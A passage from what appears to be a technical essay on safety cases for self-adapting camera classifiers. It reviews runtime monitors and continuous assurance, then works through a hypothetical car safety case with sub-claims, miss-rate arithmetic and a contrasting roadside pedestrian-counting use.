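Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network alone can be reliable enough, so they propose certifying it together with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups the internal features of past inputs into boxes and records whether the network's answers in each box were right. It accepts a new answer if the input's features fall in a box with a good record. They leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work.

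Adaptation would undermine this monitor because each update changes the features, so the old boxes no longer match them. The operator could compute the features with the frozen model instead. The monitor would then check whether an input was familiar, but not whether the adapted model's answer was right.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive project that combined a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers want to update the safety case during use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several such methods, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses how confidence in an argument should change over time. But updating a safety case requires informative evidence, and according to *CUBICS* (2026),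 runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure.

After an update, the assessor also has to decide which parts of the case still hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that if a changed component still meets its interface contract, engineers may need to reassess only that component. For an adapting classifier, a contract that covers only the format and timing of answers would be too weak, because a collapsed model would still meet it. The contract would also have to cover accuracy, which nobody can check without labels.

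There appears to be no published safety case from 2025 or 2026 for a perception model that updates itself without labels. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that even general guidance for AI in operation remains vague.

### A model safety case

The following safety case covers a hypothetical car whose camera classifier adapts its scales and shifts. A program clamps them to an envelope and restores the source values every night. The car has a separate radar for detecting pedestrians, and it brakes if either the camera or the radar detects one.

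**Top claim:** In clear weather, rain and fog, the car fails to brake for at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in its path.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Main assumption | Can current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The scales and shifts stay in the envelope | Proof or thorough tests of the clamping and reset code | The computer and its memory work correctly | Yes |
| 2. Every model in the envelope misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100, in each condition | Bounds for the whole envelope on labelled images | The images match those in service | **No**, for a deep network in new conditions |
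| 3. The radar misses at most 1 in 100, in each condition | At least 299 failure-free trials per condition | The trials match real encounters | Possibly, depending on the radar |
| 4. The camera and radar fail independently | Joint trials, including crowded scenes and fog | The trials include the shared causes of failure | **Not yet**; separate tests cannot show it |
| 5. The car detects when it has left the listed conditions | Tests of a light sensor and visibility meter | These sensors respond to every relevant change | **Only in part** |
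| 6. The car can stop in time | Braking and timing tests | The road has the expected grip | Yes, up to a set speed |
| 7. Adaptation reduces missed pedestrians | Long labelled comparisons with the frozen model | Future streams resemble the tested ones | **No**; results vary between runs |
| 8. A monitor stops harmful adaptation in time | Tests of missed failures and delays | Errors lower the model's confidence | **No**, from unlabelled images alone |

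If sub-claims 2 to 4 hold, the car misses at most 1/100 × 1/100 of pedestrians, or 1 in 10,000. If we are 95% confident in each of the two miss rates, we are only about 90% confident in both, so the trials would need a stricter standard. Sub-claim 7 isn't needed for the top claim, but without it there is no reason to accept the risk of adaptation.

Without sub-claim 2, the camera might miss every pedestrian, and only the radar's 1 in 100 would remain. How much collapse is tolerable depends on the frozen model. Suppose the frozen model misses 1% of pedestrians, and the adapted one misses 0.5% when it works and all of them when it has collapsed. If f is the share of time it spends collapsed, adaptation breaks even when

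0.005(1 − f) + f = 0.01

This gives f = 0.5%, or about seven minutes a day. A single collapse could last much longer than that before the nightly reset.

In thick fog, the frozen model might miss 40% of pedestrians and the adapted one 10%. Adaptation would be better on average even if the adapted model were collapsed almost a third of the time, which supports the view that freezing can be a hazard. But even with the radar, the car would miss at least 1 pedestrian in 1,000, ten times the limit. Whichever model it uses, the car should slow down or not drive in such fog.

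The one-sided rule from the section on fallbacks would repair part of the argument. The car would brake if either the frozen or the adapted model detected a pedestrian, so sub-claim 2 would only have to cover the frozen model. Developers can test the frozen model with 299 failure-free trials in each condition. The case would also need a new sub-claim about false braking, supported by a firm limit on how often the adapted model alone can brake the car. Adaptation could still help, but the top claim would no longer depend on it.

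### The same classifier at the roadside

Now suppose a town uses the classifier to count cars and pedestrians before deciding where to build a crossing. The top claim might be that the classifier misclassifies at most 10% of the objects it counts each month. To check this, staff label 400 randomly chosen objects a month. If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of the monthly estimate is 1.1 percentage points. If the classifier fails the check, staff discard that month's counts or redo them by running the frozen model on the saved video.

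Adaptation is acceptable here, even though nobody can prove that the envelope is safe or that an unlabelled monitor would catch a failure. People can find and correct the errors before anyone acts on the counts, so a collapse loses some data and wastes some staff time. The same evidence is too weak to justify adaptation in the car, which brakes or fails to brake before anyone can label the image.

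The verdict would change if the town later used the counts to control a traffic light that skips the pedestrian phase when nobody seems to be waiting. Even with the same model, camera and error rate, a pedestrian the model missed could step into traffic before the next monthly check. The town would need a new safety case before connecting the light.
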